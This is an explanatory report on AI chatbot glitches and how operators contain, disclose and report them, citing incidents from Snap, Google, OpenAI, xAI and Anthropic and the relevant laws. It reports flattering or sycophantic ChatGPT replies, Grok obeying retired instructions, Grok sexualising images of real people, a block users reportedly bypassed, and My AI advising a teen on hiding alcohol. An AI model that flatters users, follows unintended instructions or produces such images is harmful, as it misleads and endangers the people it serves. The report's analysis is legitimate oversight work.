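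The table covers incidents for which at least some dates are public. The last column is calculated from the other dates, starting when the fault was introduced or, if that is unknown, at the first public sign.

| Incident | Fault introduced | First public sign | First mitigation | Full repair | Time to first mitigation / full repair (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My AI's Story | Not disclosed | 15 August 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |
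| Gemini's images of people | Early February 2024, at launch | By 21 February | 22 February, function paused | August 2024, gradual return | About 3 weeks / 6 to 7 months |
| ChatGPT's gibberish | Not disclosed | 20 February 2024, by 23:40 UTC | Not disclosed | 21 February, 07:14 UTC | Unknown / 7 h 34 min |
| ChatGPT outage | Not disclosed | 17 June 2024, 11:20 a.m. Pacific | Rollback, time not disclosed | 1:55 p.m. | Unknown / 2 h 35 min |
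| Flattering GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April, prompt edit | 29 April, rollback complete | About 3 days / 5 days |
| Grok's retired instructions | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific | Morning of 8 July | 8 July, 3:13 p.m., switched off on X | By 11 July | About 16 h / at most 4 days |
| Claude's routing | 5 August 2025 | Early August | 4 September, fix begun | 18 September | 30 days / 44 days |
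| Claude's corrupted probabilities | 25 August 2025 | Not disclosed | 2 September, rollback | 2 September | 8 days / 8 days |
| Claude's top-k error | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not disclosed | 4 September, first rollback | Not disclosed | 9 or 10 days / unknown |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 April, fix | 10 April | 15 days / 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit | 16 April 2026 | Not disclosed | 20 April, line removed | 20 April | 4 days / 4 days |
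| ChatGPT's goblins | Not disclosed | November 2025 | Mid-March 2026, Nerdy retired | Not disclosed | About 4 months / unknown |

Snap disclosed none of the times for My AI. OpenAI has not said when it released the bug behind the gibberish, when the engine problem of June 2024 began or when training first rewarded goblins. For the top-k error, Anthropic did not say when it rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution or when it changed to an exact method. It probably could not tell which complaint was the first sign of each Claude fault, because the faults overlapped. xAI announced on 11 July that it had removed the retired instructions, but did not say when.

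In this set, faults that anyone could recognise in a screenshot lasted hours or days, while those that only made answers somewhat worse tended to last weeks. This pattern is plausible, but the set is not a fair sample. Operators mostly explain incidents that have already embarrassed them, so the set omits quick repairs that attracted no attention, which makes operators look slower than they are. It also omits faults that nobody has noticed or explained, which has the opposite effect. Nine of the 12 cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only the My AI and Grok cases involve a chatbot inside a social app. Almost all the dates come from the operators.

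### Narrowing a feature

Google's repair took longest partly because Google had no earlier version to restore. Gemini had been generating images of people for only three weeks when Google paused the feature in February 2024. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show people of different origins, so that a request for football players would not always produce the same type of person. But Google had not allowed for requests where that variety was clearly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests outright.

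According to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), Google admitted on Wednesday 21 February that Gemini was "missing the mark", paused its generation of images of people on Thursday and published an explanation on Friday. Gemini could still chat and generate images of other subjects, such as dogs or houses. The pause also took the function away from people whose requests had worked, such as those who wanted a picture of a grandmother for a birthday card.

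Google had said that a new version would come soon. In a note to staff, which Michigan Public (2024) quotes from an NPR report, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch procedures, more robust evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Images of people returned only about six months later, with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying users, at first only in English. 9to5Google quotes further limits, including a ban on photorealistic images of identifiable people and on any depiction of minors. These limits reduced the number of things that could go wrong at once, though they would not have prevented the historical errors.

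xAI narrowed Grok's image functions in stages in January 2026, after users had instructed the chatbot to sexualise photos of real people, including children. This was a failure of safeguards rather than a glitch. Users requested the images deliberately and Grok did what they asked, because xAI had not effectively blocked such requests. The case is still useful here, since an operator could use the same limits to contain a glitch.

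Grok's image editing on X was at first limited to paying subscribers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 9 January that everyone else could still edit images in Grok's separate app and on its website, and objected that X was letting people pay to keep undressing women in public threads. According to DW, the restriction was meant to prevent abuse by anonymous users. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify but doesn't stop them from making the images.

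On 14 January, X announced that users, including subscribers, could no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). It also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal (Channels Television, *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash*, 2026). The next day, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several reports that the editing block was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) cited reports that it was easy to bypass.

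Google's pause was probably easier to enforce because the rule was simpler. Software that enforces xAI's rule has to decide whether a picture shows a real person and whether the clothing is revealing, and users can try different wordings until one gets through. Users can also get around a limit by country by disguising their location. A narrow limit leaves more of the feature available, but the software has to make more decisions and can make more mistakes.

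### When users want the old version back

Changing versions may also take away something people depend on. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, without a period in which ordinary users could choose between the two models. According to Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in a Reddit question session with the OpenAI team.

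Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI decided within 24 hours to bring GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some users had grown attached to the model's warm and compliant manner. OpenAI later said that some had "needed more time", according to TechRadar.

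That time ended on 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* describes users in mourning. Developers could still use the model through the company's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. This figure understates demand, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose the model. Even 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users can be several hundred thousand people.

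Keeping an old version available gives users time to adapt and gives the operator a version to roll back to. But it takes up chips and staff time, and the operator must test every new prompt or filter on one more model. The agreeable manner that people missed in GPT-4o was closely related to the flattery OpenAI had tried to reduce, so keeping the model meant keeping some of the flattery. Advance notice and a period when both models were available would at least have spared users the surprise.

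### Acting early or waiting for proof

The argument for acting before the cause is known is that users are being harmed in the meantime. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the cause. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it rolled back Sonnet 4's sampling code without having reproduced the fault in that model.

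Waiting also has advantages. If the suspected change didn't cause the fault, rolling it back leaves the fault in place and adds a disruption. If Anthropic had responded to the complaints of August 2025 by restoring an older Claude model, its router could still have sent requests to the wrong servers. There may also be no fault. Chen and colleagues found that 11% of the AI incidents reported by automatic monitors were false alarms. A rollback or restart can erase evidence that engineers need, and a rollback may fail, as OpenAI's did in June 2024.

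A rough calculation can help with the decision. Acting now is worthwhile if

p × h × t > c

Here p is the probability that the step removes the fault, h is the number of replies the fault spoils per hour, t is the number of hours until engineers would otherwise repair it, and c is the number of replies the step itself would spoil. Suppose a fault spoils 1,000 replies an hour, a proper repair is ten hours away and a rollback has a 60% chance of working. The rollback would save 6,000 replies on average. If it would also spoil 5,000, it is still worthwhile, with a net gain of 1,000. But switching off one function would be better if that saved 3,000 replies and spoiled 200, a net gain of 2,800.

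In practice the operator has to guess most of these numbers, and some errors matter more than others. One dangerous answer about medicine can matter more than thousands of stray Thai characters, so a small chance of serious harm may justify a shutdown even when the number of bad replies alone would not. A slight decline in style rarely justifies more than an edit to the prompt until engineers know more.

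Copes recommends the smallest reversible step that reduces the harm and preserves the evidence. For example, engineers can take a faulty server out of service without restarting it, so they can examine it later. They can also start by rolling back a tenth of the traffic. If those users' replies improve while everyone else's stay bad, the engineers have good evidence for rolling back the rest. If nothing changes, they have disrupted far fewer people than a full rollback would have. To save time, *Deployment Corrections* proposes that companies decide in advance who may restrict a model and which signs should trigger a restriction automatically.

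## What users and regulators are told

After containing a fault, an operator must decide what to tell people. Someone who got bad advice about medicine needs to know that the chatbot was malfunctioning at the time, and an app company needs to know whether the fault was in its own code or its supplier's. Users and app companies depend largely on what the operator chooses to publish, because few of the glitches described so far must be reported by law.

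### What a status page measures

A status page is a public web page on which an operator reports whether its service is working. It relies mainly on two measurements, the share of requests that fail and the time that replies take. Operators often summarise the first as availability:

availability = 1 − failed requests / all requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests in an hour. It returns an error message for 500 of them and gibberish for another 8,000. The gibberish doesn't lower availability, because the servers delivered those replies on time, so availability is 99.95% and the status page stays green.

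Averaging can hide real failures. On its status page, for instance in *Elevated conversation errors for Free and Go users* (2026), OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types. If a model that handles 2% of the traffic fails completely for three hours, the combined figure for a 30-day month falls by less than 0.01 percentage points, while availability for people who use only that model falls by about 0.4 points.

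Staff can also post a notice by hand, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT produced gibberish in February 2024. But somebody first has to spot the bad replies, which is much harder than spotting a jump in error messages.

OpenAI posted several notices about ChatGPT errors in November 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Issues* (2026) consists of two identical messages, posted five minutes apart, about a "potential issue" on 5 November. On 18 November the company said it had identified elevated errors for Free and Go users and was working on a mitigation. UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) describes another incident on 25 November, first reported at about 1:48 p.m. Kyiv time, with Ukrainian complaints peaking at 1:51 p.m. OpenAI apparently acknowledged these problems within minutes, but its notices give only the time of posting, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact delay.

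Quick notices can be imprecise. On 25 November, OpenAI's first notice named the Team, Business and Pro plans, while its status page listed Business, Pro, Plus and Education. OpenAI is also not consistently quick to report problems. When it promptly acknowledged an outage on 1 December, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* described this as a welcome exception and criticised the company for too often leaving outages unacknowledged.

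Downdetector, a website that counts users' complaints, offers an independent check. On 1 December, reports peaked at more than 1,400, compared with a normal level of 26. Users can complain even when no request technically failed, so a site like this can also pick up gibberish. But it can't easily distinguish a broken chatbot from a broken internet connection, and a slight decline in quality barely raises the count.

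The first of Anthropic's faults of summer 2025 began on 5 August. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public incident on its status page about four weeks later, in the first week of September. It posted details on 9 September, thanked users for reports that had helped it isolate the bugs, and closed the incident on 17 September with a link to its postmortem.

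The early details Anthropic gave were partly wrong. On 9 September, the company listed two faults and said both had been resolved, the first on 4 September. It later identified three in its postmortem, and the routing fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September. A developer who read the status page on 10 September would have had reason to stop looking for bad replies too early. The notice was still useful, because people learned from it which models to distrust and that the decline they had noticed was real.

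### A chatbot's account of its own fault

When a status page shows no problem, users often ask the chatbot itself what is wrong. Decrypt's *ChatGPT Went ‘Off the Rails’ With Wild Hallucinations* (2024) reports that when ChatGPT was producing gibberish in February 2024, it told one user that a "technical hiccup" had made its previous message repeat itself and turn into nonsense. There was a technical fault, but ChatGPT, like Grok, could not see its servers' logs to diagnose it. It had only the conversation, and an apology that mentions a technical problem is a likely continuation of a conversation that contains a page of nonsense.

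Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, explains why the apology proves so little. For two possible causes A and B:

odds of A after the statement = odds of A before × P(statement | A) / P(statement | B)

A faulty kernel and a sampling temperature set too high put similar nonsense into the conversation, so the chatbot is about equally likely to blame a "technical hiccup" in either case. The ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1, so the chatbot's statement barely changes the odds of one cause against the other.

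A chatbot can report a fault correctly if the app gives it the relevant records. For example, a function might return "reminder not saved, database error at 14:02", which the chatbot could pass on. The record is then the evidence, and the user should ideally see it directly. Access to the status page helps less. In August 2026, Grok assured users that the page showed no incidents, but even if that was correct, users couldn't tell from it whether Grok was producing gibberish.

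Relying on a chatbot's explanation of its own glitch can do damage. If the chatbot says it has mixed up two customers' data, the user may report a leak that never happened, and if it denies a real leak, the user may not report it. When a newspaper prints the chatbot's answer as a company statement, the company no longer has to make one and can later disown the answer if it proves embarrassing. Reporters can avoid this by describing the answer as the chatbot's output and asking the company to confirm it. Operators could instruct their chatbots to say that they can't see the cause of a fault and to link to a complaint form.

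### From one sentence to a full postmortem

Operators' own statements vary enormously in detail. The table compares seven of them.

| Disclosure | Cause | Dates of the fault | Share or number affected | Why the operator missed it | What will change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap on My AI's Story, 2023 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT's gibberish, 2024 | Briefly | Only the times of its notices | No | No | No |
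| xAI on Grok's retired instructions, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | In general terms |
| OpenAI on the flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Early assessment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI on leaked chat titles, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for payment details | No | Yes |
| Meta's notice on Instagram accounts, 2026 | Yes | Yes | 20,225 people | No | Yes |
| Anthropic on its server faults, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the routing fault | Yes | Yes |

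Operators most often leave out how many people a fault affected. Two of the three disclosures with such a figure concern personal data. Meta's figure is public because it filed a breach notice with Maine's attorney general, although only 30 of the 20,225 people lived in Maine, according to Whittaker. Anthropic's figures are the only ones in the table about the quality of replies.

Vague wording can be accurate and still mislead. Anthropic wrote on its status page that the routing fault affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, but according to the postmortem it affected about 30% of Claude Code users at least once. The share of users affected is much more useful than the share of requests to someone deciding whether to recheck a month of work.

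If an operator publishes the exact dates of a glitch, users can find the code, letters or medical questions they should check again. Publishing the cause lets other operators look for the same fault in their own systems, particularly if it lies in a shared library or compiler. Explaining why the tests missed the fault lets outsiders judge whether the promised changes would have caught it. Detailed accounts may also improve complaints, because users learn which information engineers need.

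Companies also have reasons to withhold information. In 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked Snap for its risk assessments of My AI. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap at first declined because the assessment was a "live document" that it was still updating. It then sent three earlier versions with parts blacked out, arguing that they contained confidential business information and that revealing internal links could endanger its security.

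Lawsuits also give companies a reason to avoid frank postmortems. West Virginia's November 2026 complaint against Snap relies partly on the company's internal documents, and a postmortem could be used the same way. An app company may face more legal risk than its chatbot supplier. In suits alleging that chatbots illegally recorded conversations, the defendants are the companies that deployed the chatbots, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), which counts two such cases in 2021 and 30 in 2025.

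These objections justify leaving out only some details. Attackers can use a link to an internal document or the exact wording of a filter, but they rarely benefit from knowing when a fault began or what share of replies it spoiled. Early uncertainty is a reason to label a statement as provisional, as OpenAI did with its explanation of the flattery. Confidential disclosure to a regulator is a possible compromise, although users then have to trust the regulator to ask the right questions. Snap eventually gave the ICO complete copies of its assessments, and the published decision blacks out sensitive figures, such as the number of My AI's users in the UK.

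### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on AI incidents require reports only after serious harm or a risk of catastrophe. Whether data-breach laws require a report depends on whose information was disclosed and who received it.

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report them to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within ten if someone has died. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and they would not usually cover an ordinary chatbot in a messaging app. Article 55, which already applies, requires suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

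Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A false or insulting reply is therefore not reportable in itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 people killed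 or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An app company that only buys access to a model has no duty under this law. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and must remind minors of this every three hours. The law excludes customer-service bots and common voice assistants. It would probably cover My AI, because users can give it a name and a personality and it keeps summaries of earlier conversations.

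From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It doesn't require them to report individual glitches. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a glitch that switched off the reminders for minors could still be expensive.

Data-breach laws are older and apply whether or not a chatbot is involved. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version require the company responsible for the data to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but every state has its own, which typically lists the types of data it covers. California's would cover a name combined with a medical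 diagnosis, but not one combined with holiday plans.

The table applies these laws to three kinds of glitch, on the assumption that each one does only its usual damage.

| Law | Gibberish | Flattery | Another user's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No report | No report, unless it leads to serious harm | Possibly, if it breaches fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
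| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No report | No report | No report |
| California's SB 243 | No report | No incident report | No report |
| GDPR, EU and UK | No report | No report | Report, unless a risk is unlikely |
| US state breach laws | No report | No report | Depends on the data |

Flattery is the hardest case for these laws. If a chatbot praises someone for stopping their medication and the person dies, the supplier of the model may have to report the death under Article 55, but it first has to learn of the death and connect it to the chatbot's replies. The laws would not have required OpenAI to report that an update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

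In a letter, 42 US attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" replies might violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws. They asked 13 companies for safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, whose office helped lead the effort. A recall procedure for a chatbot would presumably resemble a rollback, but the letter only requests these measures and doesn't legally require them. A New York bill introduced in early 2026 would forbid chatbots from putting flattery before safety when they talk to minors.

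The last column of the table depends on whether the chatbot disclosed someone's real data or made it up, which often only the operator can establish. If the two bank balances in Muse's message were a stranger's, Meta may have had to report the leak, but if Muse made them up, there was no breach. The operator therefore decides from its own records whether it must report itself. A regulator can demand those records, but it first needs a reason to do so.

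### What regulators did about My AI

Regulators asked about My AI, though their published work dealt mainly with privacy and child safety. Snap met the ICO on 20 April 2023, one day after opening the chatbot to all users. The ICO asked informally for the company's data protection impact assessment, which UK law requires before any processing of personal data likely to put people at high risk. After Snap declined, the ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May and opened an investigation in June.

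On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, having provisionally found that the company had not adequately assessed the risks of My AI, particularly to children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). A final notice on the same terms would have forced Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had produced an adequate assessment. Snap submitted its fifth assessment on 22 November. The ICO accepted it and closed the case on 21 May 2024 without issuing a final notice.

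According to the decision, Snap's first four risk assessments appeared to conclude that My AI posed a high risk to users aged 13 to 17, which would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before the launch. Snap said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded this conclusion by mistake, and the ICO accepted the explanation. Still, repeating the mistake across four assessments doesn't reflect well on Snap's procedures.

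The inquiry also produced an unusually detailed public description of My AI. With each message, Snap sent OpenAI some earlier messages, an indication of whether the user was under 18, the user's city if the user had shared a location, and Snap's own instructions. Snap checked OpenAI's reply against a list of forbidden terms and displayed an error message if it found one. An error message therefore didn't necessarily mean that a server had failed. The ICO's decision covers only the risk assessment and the duty to consult, so it doesn't explain the Story of August 2023.

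In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the regulator's executive director Stephen Almond called its investigation of Snap a "warning shot for industry". The investigation improved Snap's paperwork and, by the ICO's account, led the company to demonstrate suitable safeguards, but the improvement came nine months after the first users got the chatbot.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced on 16 January 2025 that it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) says the FTC had reason to believe Snap was violating or about to violate the law, and mentions alleged risks and harms to young users. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement.

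The complaint was not public, so outsiders could not judge the evidence. The FTC noted that three commissioners voted to publish the statement and two were absent. Ferguson (2025), one of the absent commissioners, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* that the complaint misapplied the FTC Act and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. He became the FTC's chairman a few days later, which made the agency less likely to pursue the case itself.

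The complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot has apparently not moved forward. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* tells investors that the Department of Justice did not act within the legal time limit, so the complaint went back to the FTC, which has taken no further action. Snap says it has "no indication" that the agency will. In *Snap tells investors 'no indication' of FTC action over 'My AI' chatbot*, Swift (2025) noticed the same wording in November 2025 and described it as a softening of the company's earlier warnings.

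Several states have since gone to court. Utah sued Snap on 30 June 2025, and some of its claims concern My AI (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users*, 2025). Texas sued on 11 February 2026 and listed the chatbot among the features it considers addictive (FOX 4, *Texas sues Snapchat alleging addictive design and child safety violations*, 2026).

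West Virginia's suit of 5 November 2026 accuses Snap of releasing My AI to minors after too little testing. It cites newspaper tests in which the chatbot told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) adds two claims about data. My AI can allegedly use a child's location even in Ghost Mode, which hides the location from friends. Snap also allegedly told users that it did not share private communications with service providers, although it sent My AI conversations to OpenAI and some of their content to Microsoft for advertising.

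The ICO's decision supports part of the state's account. It describes the transfers to OpenAI and Microsoft and states that Snap passed on a user's city if the user had given the app access to their location. That permission is separate from the Ghost Mode setting, which hides a user's location from friends, so the claim about Ghost Mode is at least plausible. The state's claims are still unproven, and the court has yet to decide whether Snap misled people about these practices.

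### Incident databases

Public incident databases are meant to keep a lasting record of AI failures, including those that nobody is legally required to report. The AI Incident Database invites people to submit reports and groups those about the same event under one number. The gibberish ChatGPT produced in February 2024 is Incident 642, which has five reports. One is a copy of Decrypt's article, which readers can still consult if the original disappears.

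Entries based on a news article also have its weaknesses. The entry gives the same late end time as Gizmodo, which contradicts OpenAI's status page. It also includes ChatGPT's remark about a "technical hiccup" next to OpenAI's explanation, so a careless reader could count them as two sources for the cause.

Most entries in an incident database start with press coverage, so it mainly records faults that make a good story. A chatbot that writes nonsense or insults people soon appears in it, but one that gives slightly worse answers for a month may never appear. The number of entries therefore can't show how often chatbots fail or which company's product is safest. A company that publishes a candid postmortem may even look worse than one that publishes nothing, because journalists can use the postmortem to write a story.

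The new reporting laws will do little to fill this gap soon. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A database editor who wants to know what happened in a particular incident will still need a news article, a court document or the operator's own account.
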